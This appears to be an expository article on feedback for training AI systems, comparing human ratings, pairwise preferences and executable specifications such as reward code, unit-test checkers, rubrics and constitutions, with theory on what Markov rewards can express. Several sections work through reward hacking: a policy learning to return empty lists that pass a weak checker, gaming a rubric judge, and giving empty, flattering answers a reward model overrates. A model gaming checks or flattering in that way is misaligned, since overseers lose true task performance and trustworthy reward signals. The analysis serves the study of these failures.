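# Executable Specifications Compared with Ratings as Feedback for AI Systems

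## Ratings, preferences and executable specifications: what an overseer can hand over

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it tries and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The overseer, meaning the person or organisation whose judgement the training should follow, can supply the scores by judging samples of behaviour one at a time. The overseer can also write an executable specification, which is a description of good behaviour that a machine can apply to behaviour nobody has looked at yet. It may be a program, a set of tests, a list of marking criteria or a page of principles in ordinary English.

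Developers of language models use both ratings and executable specifications as feedback, often on the same model. The two differ in what they can express, how easy they are to get right, and how they fail when a model is trained on them.

### The training loop

The system in training is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the system has observed so far. Actions are motor commands for a robot and pieces of text for a language model, which strings many of them together to produce a complete answer. The system receives a reward, a single number, after some or all of its actions. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

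Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining elements in order of first appearance, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. During training, the model might write eight different programs for this request. If two are correct and score 1 while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. A common family of algorithms subtracts this average from each score, which gives the correct programs +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and then adjusts the model's parameters to make each program more or less probable in proportion. Training repeats this process many times across thousands of requests.

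This procedure works the same way whether the scores come from a person, a neural network or a ten-line script. The overseer has to express whatever they care about through a single number, the score.

### From judgements to a reward model

The simplest judgement is a rating. The programmer reads one program and gives it 4 out of 5, perhaps because it works but runs slowly on long lists. Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that it is too expensive to have people score all of it. Their method is the core of what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a small sample, a second neural network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the policy trains against the predictions. With ratings,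 fitting the reward model is ordinary regression. The model takes a program as input and outputs a number, and training shrinks the gap between that number and the person's rating.

Most developers ask for a comparison instead. Suppose program A goes through the list and keeps the first copy of each element, while program B turns the list into a set and sorts it, which loses the original order. The programmer picks A, and that choice is a preference label. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert observes that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons and keeps ratings as extra information. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because people found them easier to give in some domains.

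A pile of choices is not yet a score, and the usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(0.5)), or about 0.82, that the programmer will pick A. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. It is 0.20 for a choice of A and would have been 1.70 for a choice of B. Adjusting the network to lower the total penalty over all labels raises the scores of preferred items and lowers those of rejected items.

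The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Because the scores have no natural zero, Christiano and colleagues rescaled them to a fixed mean and spread before using them as rewards. They compare the scheme to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. To allow for carelessness, they also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This correction lowers the 0.82 above to 0.79, and the prediction cannot exceed 0.95, however large the gap in scores.

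In their set-up, three processes ran side by side. The policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour and could choose either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The reward model kept training on the growing collection of answers. Because the clips came from the current policy, the labels continued to cover its behaviour as it changed.

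A preference label leaves out the reason for the choice. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with feedback in words, describes preference training as the most compressed end of a range that begins with full written critiques. A judgement such as "A is better because it handles the edge case" is reduced to the fact that A won. The programmer who rejected program B did so because of the order of the elements, but B may also have been shorter and used different variable names, and the label does not record which difference mattered. Only many more labels, on pairs that differ in other ways, can separate these explanations.

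### Four forms of executable specification

An executable specification is a statement that people can read, dispute and edit. A trained reward model also scores new behaviour without consulting the overseer, but no one wrote its content. It generalises from examples, and what it learned is spread over the weights of a network, so an overseer who dislikes one of its scores cannot open it and correct the line responsible. Executable specifications come in four main forms, and the duplicate-removal request can be expressed in all of them.

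| Form | For duplicate removal | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | One point for each test passed, minus 0.01 for each line of the program | Interpreter |
| Checker (unit tests) | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 2, 3, 4]; [3, 1, 3] gives [3, 1]; [ ] gives [ ] | Interpreter |
| Checker (condition on the output) | No element appears twice | Interpreter |
| Rubric | Every distinct element of the input is in the output (4 points); no element appears twice (3); elements stay in order of first appearance (2); the code is easy to read (1) | Language model, one criterion at a time |
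| Constitution | Prefer the answer that does what the person asking most plausibly needs and is open about the cases it does not handle | Language model, often comparing two answers |

Reward code is a program that computes a number from states, actions or outputs. In robotics, it might add forward speed and subtract energy use. People used to write all of it by hand, but language models now write some of it from a description in words.

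A checker only accepts or rejects an answer. Research papers often call checkers verifiers, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, sorts them by what they compare an answer with. Some extract a final answer and match it against a known solution. Others execute the answer, as when a test suite runs a program or when Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, checks a proof. The review also counts language models that compare an answer with a reference, so "verifier" does not always mean a program with fixed rules.

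Checkers that run as code differ in how much they can specify. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning informal requests into checkable statements, ranks program specifications by expressiveness, with tests at the bottom. A test specifies the output for only one input. The three tests in the table don't specify the output for any other list, so a program that merely stores the three answers passes them all. A condition on the output applies to every input, although it may constrain each output only loosely.

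The four forms differ more fundamentally in their executor, meaning whatever applies the specification, than in their length or format. An interpreter applies code literally. Deterministic code gives the same verdict on the same input every time, and a misplaced comparison sign takes effect as typed, even if the overseer meant something else.

When the specification is a rubric, a language model usually executes it by acting as a judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric that splits quality into explicit criteria, a judge that assesses each one, and a formula that combines the results into a single reward. This method can reward qualities that no existing program reliably measures, such as code readability, but the reward then depends on how accurately the judge assesses the work.

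A constitution is the least literally executable kind of specification. *How to specify an alignment target*, a forum post, divides setting a training target into three steps: a high-level idea, a detailed specification that other people can discuss, and a trainable encoding, which is whatever the training procedure takes as input. The specification and the encoding are nearly the same for reward code but very different in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. A language model uses the written principles to revise its own answers, and the revised answers become training examples. The model also uses the principles to rank pairs of answers. These rankings, together with human rankings for helpfulness, train a preference model that supplies the reward.

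A constitution is executable in the sense that nobody has to consult the overseer about each new answer, but it does not determine the verdicts. Two competent judges can read "what the person asking most plausibly needs" and rank programs A and B in opposite ways, so changing the judge can change the reward even when the document stays the same. Constitutional AI also keeps the fitting step of RLHF, with a model replacing some of the people who supply the labels. The comparison between written specifications and preference labels is therefore less clear-cut for constitutions than for code.

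### How a checker goes wrong

The condition "no element appears twice" is too weak to specify duplicate removal, though it sounds like a fair description. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it on every input, because an empty list has no elements to repeat.

This is a false positive, a wrong output that a checker accepts. The duplicate-removal request can also produce false negatives, right outputs that a checker rejects, because its wording is ambiguous. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) opens with this request, which comes from a set of Python exercises called HumanEval. In that exercise, a correct program drops every number that occurs more than once, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. But the written instruction could also mean keeping one copy of each number.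 If a colleague wrote tests for the HumanEval reading, the tests would reject every program that did what the programmer in the running example wants.

Endres and colleagues give a one-line condition, written by the language model GPT-4, for each reading. For the intended reading, every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input. The empty list also meets this condition, because it has no numbers to check. For the other reading, the output must have as many distinct numbers as the input, and a program that returns the list unchanged meets this condition. Each condition holds for a correct program under its reading, but also for a program that does no work. The extreme case, as they note, is the condition "true", which holds for any program.

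More clauses help. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which concerns machine-written specifications in Lean, includes a specification for a sorted version of the task. It requires the output to have no duplicates, be in strictly ascending order, and have the same members as the input. The clause about members rules out an empty list as the output for a non-empty input. For the unsorted task, the programmer would have to replace the ascending-order clause with one that keeps members in the order they first appear in the input. That clause is harder to state than the other two, and it is easy to forget because most test lists are already in order.

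A rubric written in prose has the same problem. If a judge applies it literally to the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function that always returns an empty list scores 6 out of 10. It loses the 4 points for keeping every distinct element but gets 3 for having no repeats, 2 for order (nothing is out of place) and 1 for being very easy to read. A more sensible judge might refuse the points for order and award 4. Either way, the function gets a good part of the reward without doing the task, and how much it gets depends on who or what applies the rubric.

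### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

False positives are a minor problem in a one-off check, but training can teach the model to produce more of them. The true reward is what the overseer wants, here a function that works. The proxy reward is the signal training uses instead, here acceptance by the condition. Suppose that before training the model writes 60 right programs out of 100, along with 15 wrong ones whose outputs happen to contain no repeats. The condition accepts all 75. The 15 wrong programs occasionally include one that returns an empty list. A genuine attempt sometimes contains a bug and scores 0, whereas the empty-list program always passes, so its probability tends to grow over many rounds. If the model ends up writing only that program, the proxy reward will have risen from 0.75 to 1 and the true reward will have fallen from 0.60 to 0.

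The same numbers show why a checker's error rate measured before training can mislead. *Checking the Checkers* defines the false positive rate as the probability that a checker accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. Before training, this was 15 out of 40, or 37.5 per cent. After training, it was 100 per cent, because the policy changed which wrong programs it wrote while the checker stayed the same. The rate also depends on what the overseer counts as right. If only valid reasoning should earn the reward, accepting a correct answer that rests on a faulty argument is also a false positive.

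Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stays the same. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if its expected value can never increase while the expected true reward decreases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy ends up with less true reward than a base policy. The collapse from 60 correct programs to none is reward hacking under any of these definitions. If a model could not write the function to begin with and learned to return empty lists, its true reward would stay at zero, so this would count as reward hacking in the broad sense but not under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

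All of this applies outside code too. A reward model is a proxy for the people whose labels trained it, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about rubrics. The policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may differ from achieving the quality the rubric was meant to capture.

### From hand-written rewards to verifiable ones

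Executable specifications are the older form of feedback. Deep reinforcement learning had its early successes in Atari video games and Go, where the score or the result of the game was already a well-defined reward. Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that lack such a reward, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They asked how one would write a reward for these tasks as a function of a robot's sensors. People would struggle to define a properly scrambled egg, even though they recognise one at once.

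In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human judgements to teach deep neural networks a reward for behaviours, such as a simulated backflip, for which a hand-written reward was hard to imagine. A system called TAMER had learned from human judgements in simpler settings from around 2009, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) (2025) traces the method's roots further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to a language model that follows instructions. The people who compared its answers worked from pages of written guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless, so RLHF already had a specification, which humans carried out. Constitutional AI, which appeared in the same year, gave part of that job to a language model.

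Programs came back as a source of rewards with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that the Tülu 3 project at the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2024. The method is the loop described above, with a checker giving the score. The model answers a mathematics problem or writes a program, the checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the tests, and the reward is 1 or 0. RLVR needs no reward model or human labels during training, but it does need a trusted answer or test for every problem in the training set.

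*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, explains that the hard part of RLHF is estimating a hidden score from noisy and inconsistent judgements, while the reward in RLVR has little noise but may be rare. If all eight programs in the example had failed, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from that request. The survey treats the two methods as complements, since checkable rewards usually cover only a narrow idea of quality and many tasks have no checker. Rubric rewards, which spread in 2025, are an attempt to give such tasks explicit criteria, as RLVR does.

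### Four questions

The choice between judging behaviour and writing a specification depends partly on what each can express. Some wishes, such as the order of elements in a list, are easy to state in code but laborious to convey by example. For others, such as pleasant prose, the reverse is true. There are also wishes that no standard reward function can represent.

A form of feedback that can express what an overseer wants is of little use if people make mistakes when writing it. The programmer who typed "no element appears twice" knew what duplicate removal means but still specified it incorrectly. Raters also make errors when they are tired or rushed, and they disagree with each other, so the difficulty of writing a correct specification has to be weighed against these problems. That difficulty also depends on who is writing, and language models now draft many specifications.

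Exploitability concerns what happens to an imperfect signal once a policy trains against it. Ratings, preferences and executable specifications are all imperfect, but they may differ in how quickly a policy finds a flaw, how much true reward it loses by exploiting that flaw, and how easily the overseer notices and repairs it. A condition the overseer can read is easier to repair, but it may also be easier to exploit if the policy can read it too.

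An overseer who hands over a specification takes on a security problem as well as the problem of saying what is wanted. This security problem hardly arises with ratings, because they are not executed. Reward code has to be run, and a stranger or another model may have written it. A test suite runs whatever program the policy has produced. A language model that applies a rubric reads text from the policy, which may include sentences meant to influence its verdict.

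## Theory: what each form of feedback can express

The standard reward function in reinforcement learning takes the current state, the chosen action and the next state, and returns a number. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it depends only on the latest transition. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The value of a policy is its average return.

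Much of the field works from the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004: every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. For some goals, however, no suitable Markov reward exists, so neither code nor ratings can supply one. If one always existed, an overseer could choose between code and ratings on convenience alone.

### Three kinds of task

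*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the task an overseer has in mind from the reward meant to convey it. It considers three kinds of task: a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, a finer ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a ranking of trajectories, which are individual runs of a fixed length. A trajectory ranking can express a preference for reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty.

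A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. In a weaker version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. A reward expresses a ranking of policies if their values follow the required order, and a ranking of trajectories if their returns do. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

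### A task with no Markov reward

A small example proves the point. A robot alternates between room A and room B regardless of its actions, and in each room it sets the lamp to warm (action 1) or cool (action 2). The policy (1,2) chooses warm in A and cool in B. The overseer wants the rooms to match, at either setting, so (1,1) and (2,2) are acceptable and (1,2) and (2,1) are not.

Let d_A and d_B be the discounted number of visits to each room. With γ = 0.9 and a start in room A, they are about 5.26 and 4.74. The robot's actions do not affect where it goes next, so all four policies have the same d_A and d_B. The value of a policy is therefore

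V(i,j) = d_A × R(A,i) + d_B × R(B,j)

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives d_A × [R(A,1) + R(A,2)] + d_B × [R(B,1) + R(B,2)]. Adding the values of the two unacceptable policies gives exactly the same expression, so

V(1,1) + V(2,2) = V(1,2) + V(2,1)

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of R makes this possible, for any discount factor. The proof also rules out the weaker version of the requirement.

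Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. They also give a grid-world task similar to the lamp example, in which an agent must always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. More generally, they observe that it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. In the lamp example, going from (1,1) to (2,2) means changing one room first, and either change produces a mismatch.

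The same arithmetic applies to a language model that receives two wordings of one question. The model's answers don't affect which prompts it receives, so the prompts correspond to the rooms. Suppose either of two answers is fine, provided the model gives the same one to both wordings. A score based on a single answer can't express this requirement, whether it comes from a reward model, a test suite or a judge with a rubric, so the overseer has to score the two answers together.

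### Finding a reward where one exists

For tasks that have a Markov reward, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that finds one in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For each acceptable policy, the procedure computes the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these counts, so each requirement on values becomes a linear equation or inequality.

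The procedure then requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and to beat their unacceptable neighbours by at least ε. A policy's neighbours are those that differ from it in one state. Checking these neighbours is enough because a series of one-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to the best one, and the last policy before the series enters the acceptable set must be a neighbour. A linear-programming solver makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, the solver has found a reward that expresses the task; otherwise, no such reward exists. For the lamps, the equation above prevents ε from exceeding zero.

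The procedure needs the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks, and rewards that can take any numerical value. If rewards must come from a finite set of values, the problem for policy rankings becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

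Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor sample of what overseers want, so these fractions cannot be used to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are in practice. The analysis also leaves out learning speed, although an agent can find the same best policy much faster with one reward than with another.

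An overseer who wants one particular deterministic policy and doesn't care how the others rank can always use a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that giving a reward of 1 for the action that policy would take and 0 for any other makes the policy optimal. They still treat a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the best policy and the reward has to rank the imperfect ones that training does reach.

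### Several aims, caution and keeping a way back

By that standard, Skalse and Abate find that Markov rewards fail for almost all tasks in three familiar classes. For the class that combines several objectives, they prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the overseer's ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. Suppose one delivery policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 5 and 5. An overseer who ranks policies by the lower of their two scores prefers the third. Under any weighted sum, the third policy's total is the average of the other two totals, so it cannot beat both. A single Markov reward cannot express strict priorities or minimum thresholds either, except in trivial cases.

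*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies strict priorities. It identifies a condition on preferences under which a reward needs two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first. The best policies under such rewards keep many of the convenient properties that the best policies have under single-number rewards.

Markov rewards also generally cannot express risk aversion. A cautious overseer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But the square root of a sum is not a sum of separate rewards for each step. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories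 identically, their returns can differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant, neither of which introduces risk aversion. In one known environment, where many trajectories are impossible, a Markov reward that expresses the overseer's caution may exist, but someone would have to tailor it to that environment.

The remaining class, called modal, concerns what an agent could do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a route back available, whether or not it uses it. In one fully mapped environment, an overseer could list every state with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But no single Markov reward works for every environment, because a change such as removing a bridge can alter which states have no way back. Code can express this requirement if it is allowed to search a model of the environment for a route back, but it then needs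 more input than the latest transition.

These limits apply to the reward function and not to learning as such. Specialised algorithms already solve some tasks in each class.

### Seventeen ways of stating an objective

Two alternatives to Markov rewards come closer to what people usually mean by a specification. A reward machine adds a small, finite memory to the reward. The memory state changes as events occur, and the reward for a step may depend on it. In the lamp example, the rule "give a reward of 1 when the setting matches the previous room's" needs three memory states: no previous lamp, last lamp warm, and last lamp cool. With γ = 0.9, both matching policies earn 9 and both mismatched ones earn 0. A Markov reward is a reward machine with only one memory state, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) note in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*.

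A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a whole run. It combines basic statements about a state, such as "the lamp is warm", using "and", "or" and "not" along with "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The lamp wish becomes "(always warm) or (always cool)", and the agent tries to maximise the probability that the formula is true. Someone has to supply the code or classifier that determines whether a basic statement holds.

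Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 such formalisms. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can state every ranking of policies that the other can. Five of the 17 can each express something that the other four cannot:

| Formalism | What the agent maximises | A wish of this kind |
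|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Discounted reward that depends on a finite memory | Match the previous room's lamp |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true of the run | Eventually reach the goal |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Keep long-run output high, however slow the start |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function of the expected return | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more |
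| Regularised reinforcement learning | Discounted reward minus a penalty based on the policy's action probabilities | Earn reward while acting as randomly as possible |

Each form of feedback has preferences it cannot express. A temporal-logic formula is only true or false, so it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. A long-run average is unaffected by differences that disappear after a finite time. A reward for success keeps rising with the success rate, which is wrong if the overseer doesn't care about increases beyond one half.

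One of the 17 formalisms is a direct ranking of all policies, which can express everything by definition. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method could train on the most expressive formalisms, and conclude that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They consider only policies that choose actions based on the current state, and some of their equivalences need an impractical number of separate reward functions.

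A wish can be reasonable even when no Markov reward can express it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a theorem by Bowling and colleagues under which a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the classic von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns preferences over time. An overseer who violates the axioms might be confused, but there is nothing irrational about wanting two rooms to match, as in the lamp case. That wish satisfies the four classic axioms, because one can score each run for matching and average the scores, so it must violate the fifth.

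### The price of expressiveness

An agent may be unable to learn reliably to achieve a goal even if the goal can be stated. For discounted rewards, some algorithms are probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that, with a chosen probability, they find a policy within a chosen distance of the best one after a number of samples that can be fixed in advance. That number may depend on the environment's size but not on its unknown transition probabilities.

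*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a temporal-logic goal has such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" does not, because a run that has not reached the goal after a million steps may still reach it later.

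They explain the result with two environments that look alike. The agent starts in a state where each action almost always leaves it in place. In one environment, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability p, while action 2 leads to a permanent trap with the same probability. In the other, the two actions swap roles. Repeating the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, and repeating the wrong one never does, so the agent has to work out which environment it is in. The chance that it has seen an exit after N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, and until it sees one it can only guess. With p = 0.00001 and 1,000 attempts, that chance is about 1 per cent. For any N that an algorithm promises is enough, p can be so small that the agent will probably see no exit in N attempts.

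Discounting avoids the problem by making the distant goal nearly worthless. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, even the right action has a value of only about 0.001 here, so a wrong guess loses almost no value. The guarantee still holds because discounting changes the objective, which now gives the agent little incentive to reach a goal that the overseer may care about a great deal.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety goals ("never enter a bad state") or reachability goals. They also showed that some temporal-logic goals have no equivalent discounted reward machine if the environment cannot be changed.

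*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the score by no more than that tolerance. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the score. An objective is also learnable if a program can compute its score to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward machines meet the first condition, so an overseer can add finite memory to a reward and the objective will still be learnable.

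These are all worst-case results. Agents have learned good behaviour from temporal-logic goals in experiments, and extra knowledge about the environment, such as a lower limit on p, can restore a guarantee. The theorems do not establish how often real environments resemble the pair above.

### Where code and preferences stand

How much feedback can express depends on how much of the behaviour the score takes into account, not on what produces the score, so code is not inherently more expressive than ratings. Most reward code reads the current state and action and returns a number, which makes it a Markov reward. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues also assigns a number to each step, so it has the same limits. Abel and Ho rightly rate reward-producing programs as more expressive than Markov rewards, since a program can store the last lamp setting in a variable or read a log of the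 whole run. But a person can also watch a whole run and rate it.

Preferences over whole trajectories can contain information that the reward model fitted to them cannot represent. Suppose people watch two-step clips of the robot and always prefer a clip with matching lamps to one with a mismatch. Then (1,1) and (2,2) each beat both (1,2) and (2,1), and these four preferences are consistent. A reward model that adds up a score for each step cannot represent them, because of the same equation as before. Raising the score of warm in room B so that (1,1) beats (1,2) lowers (2,2) against (2,1) by the same amount. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula gives every pair a probability of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.69 per label however many labels people provide.

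A reward model that takes the whole clip as input solves this problem. Reward models for language models usually score a complete answer, so they can represent a preference about how its parts fit together. They can't represent a preference for consistency across separate conversations unless someone changes what they score. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) introduces a kind of feedback that can express more, in which a person compares the behaviour of two agents instead of two runs.

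### How much n comparisons can tell

Written specifications may still have an advantage in how much they convey at once. A comparison has two possible answers, so n comparisons can produce at most 2^n different sequences of answers. If there are more candidate rewards than that, at least two produce the same sequence, and the comparisons cannot tell them apart. Ten comparisons can therefore identify the right reward among at most 1,024 candidates, and twenty among about a million. A 40-character line of code in an alphabet of 64 symbols is one of 2^240 possible strings, so it could in principle convey as much information as 240 comparisons.

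This argument compares upper limits, and neither form of feedback comes near its limit. Most strings of 40 characters are not valid programs, and many valid ones compute the same reward. Real comparisons also carry less than one bit, the information in a full yes-or-no answer. If a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, even a comparison with an obvious winner conveys at most about 0.71 bits. Ratings on a five-point scale raise the limit to 5^n possible records for n ratings, if people use the scale consistently.

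More importantly, an overseer rarely needs to find the exact reward. Any candidate that leads to good behaviour is enough, and these may make up a large part of the list. The candidates aren't equally plausible, either. A reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with a strong prior about what people like, so a few labels may narrow the choice considerably. The count also leaves out mistakes, because a line of code with a misplaced sign specifies the wrong reward just as precisely. The simulator experiments address how many comparisons written code saves in practice.

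### What preference data leave undetermined

Even an unlimited supply of comparisons may fit several rewards equally well, a situation called partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible for different kinds of data. Suppose people compare full trajectories and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The data then fix the reward except on transitions that the agent can never reach and except for changes of the form

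R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, while Φ is any function that gives each state a number and gives all starting states the same number. Over a run, each +γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the next step, leaving the same constant for every trajectory. The change therefore cannot affect any comparison or favor any policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that if people observe everything the agent does, their comparisons fully determine the best policy, even if they do not uniquely determine the reward function.

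This result depends on people making mistakes. If they pick A over B 82 per cent of the time, the formula implies a gap of 1.5 between the scores. If they always pick A, the data show only that A is better. For example, if three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 5 and 11, error-free choices reveal only their order, and rewards of 0, 5 and 9 fit that order equally well. This matters if an agent must choose between the middle outcome, worth 5, and an even chance of the best or worst. The gamble is worth 5.5 under the true reward, so the agent should take it, but 4.5 under the fitted reward, so the agent declines. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs environments in which a reward perfectly fits an exhaustive set of noiseless preferences but still leads to the wrong policy.

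Comparisons also place no constraint on the reward for transitions that could not happen during labelling but can happen in a new environment. If a robot learned its reward from comparisons made in a dry warehouse, its reward for driving across a wet floor depends on how the network generalises. Reward code specifies a reward for this case that the overseer can work out beforehand. That reward may still be wrong, and for modal wishes no single Markov reward can be right in every environment.

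Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are finite and that real people do not choose exactly as the formula assumes, but they do not determine how much a data set of a given size reveals. The expressiveness theorems are also limited, since they prove that a suitable reward or formula exists but not that anyone would manage to write it.

### Small errors and large losses

A reward model with a very low average error can still produce a very bad policy. Regret is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy training produces. Suppose 60 per cent of a language model's answers are good (true reward 1), 39.9 per cent are poor (true reward 0), and 0.1 per cent are empty but flattering (true reward 0). The reward model scores the good and poor answers perfectly but gives the flattering ones a 2. Its average error over these answers is 0.001 × 2, or 0.002.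 A policy that maximises the predicted reward gives only flattering answers, so its predicted reward is 2 and its true reward is 0. The best policy gives only good answers and has a true reward of 1, so the regret is 1, the largest possible.

The example works for any average error ε above zero, because the flattering answer's share of the data can be set to ε/2. Low average error on answers from the original model therefore isn't enough to guarantee low regret. The guarantee also depends on m, the smallest probability of any answer in the data. The error on a single answer is at most ε/m, and the regret at most 2ε/m. If m is 0.001, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. A language model can produce so many different answers that m is practically zero and the bound is useless. Collecting new labels as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps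 because the flattering answer stops being rare once the policy favours it.

A checker's error rate on a sample is misleading in the same way, as the empty-list program showed, but with code an overseer sometimes doesn't need a sample. For example, exactly one list meets the Lean specification for sorted duplicate removal for any given input, so no wrong output can pass, even in rare cases.

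## Simulator experiments: reward code written by language models

Robot simulators are convenient for testing how many comparisons written code saves in practice. Researchers can train many policies with few resources, watch them on video, and score them with a measure hidden from the method under test. Since 2023, much of this work has used reward code that a language model writes, so the overseer doesn't have to program.

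### How Eureka writes a reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combined the language model GPT-4 with a trial-and-error search, and most later methods follow the same loop. The loop starts with a prompt containing a short task description, such as "to open the cabinet door", and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe. Variable names in this code, such as `fingertip_pos`, are almost descriptions. The prompt leaves out any reward that came with the environment.

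GPT-4 then writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program from the first round ran. The simulator trains a separate policy on each working program, and a success measure supplied with the task scores the policies. The program that produced the best policy goes on to the next round.

In one task, a simulated human-like hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early program for this task looked like this, with the simulator's own syntax removed:

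```
def compute_reward(object_rot, goal_rot):
    rot_diff = abs(sum(object_rot * goal_rot) - 1) / 2
    return exp(-20 * rot_diff)
```

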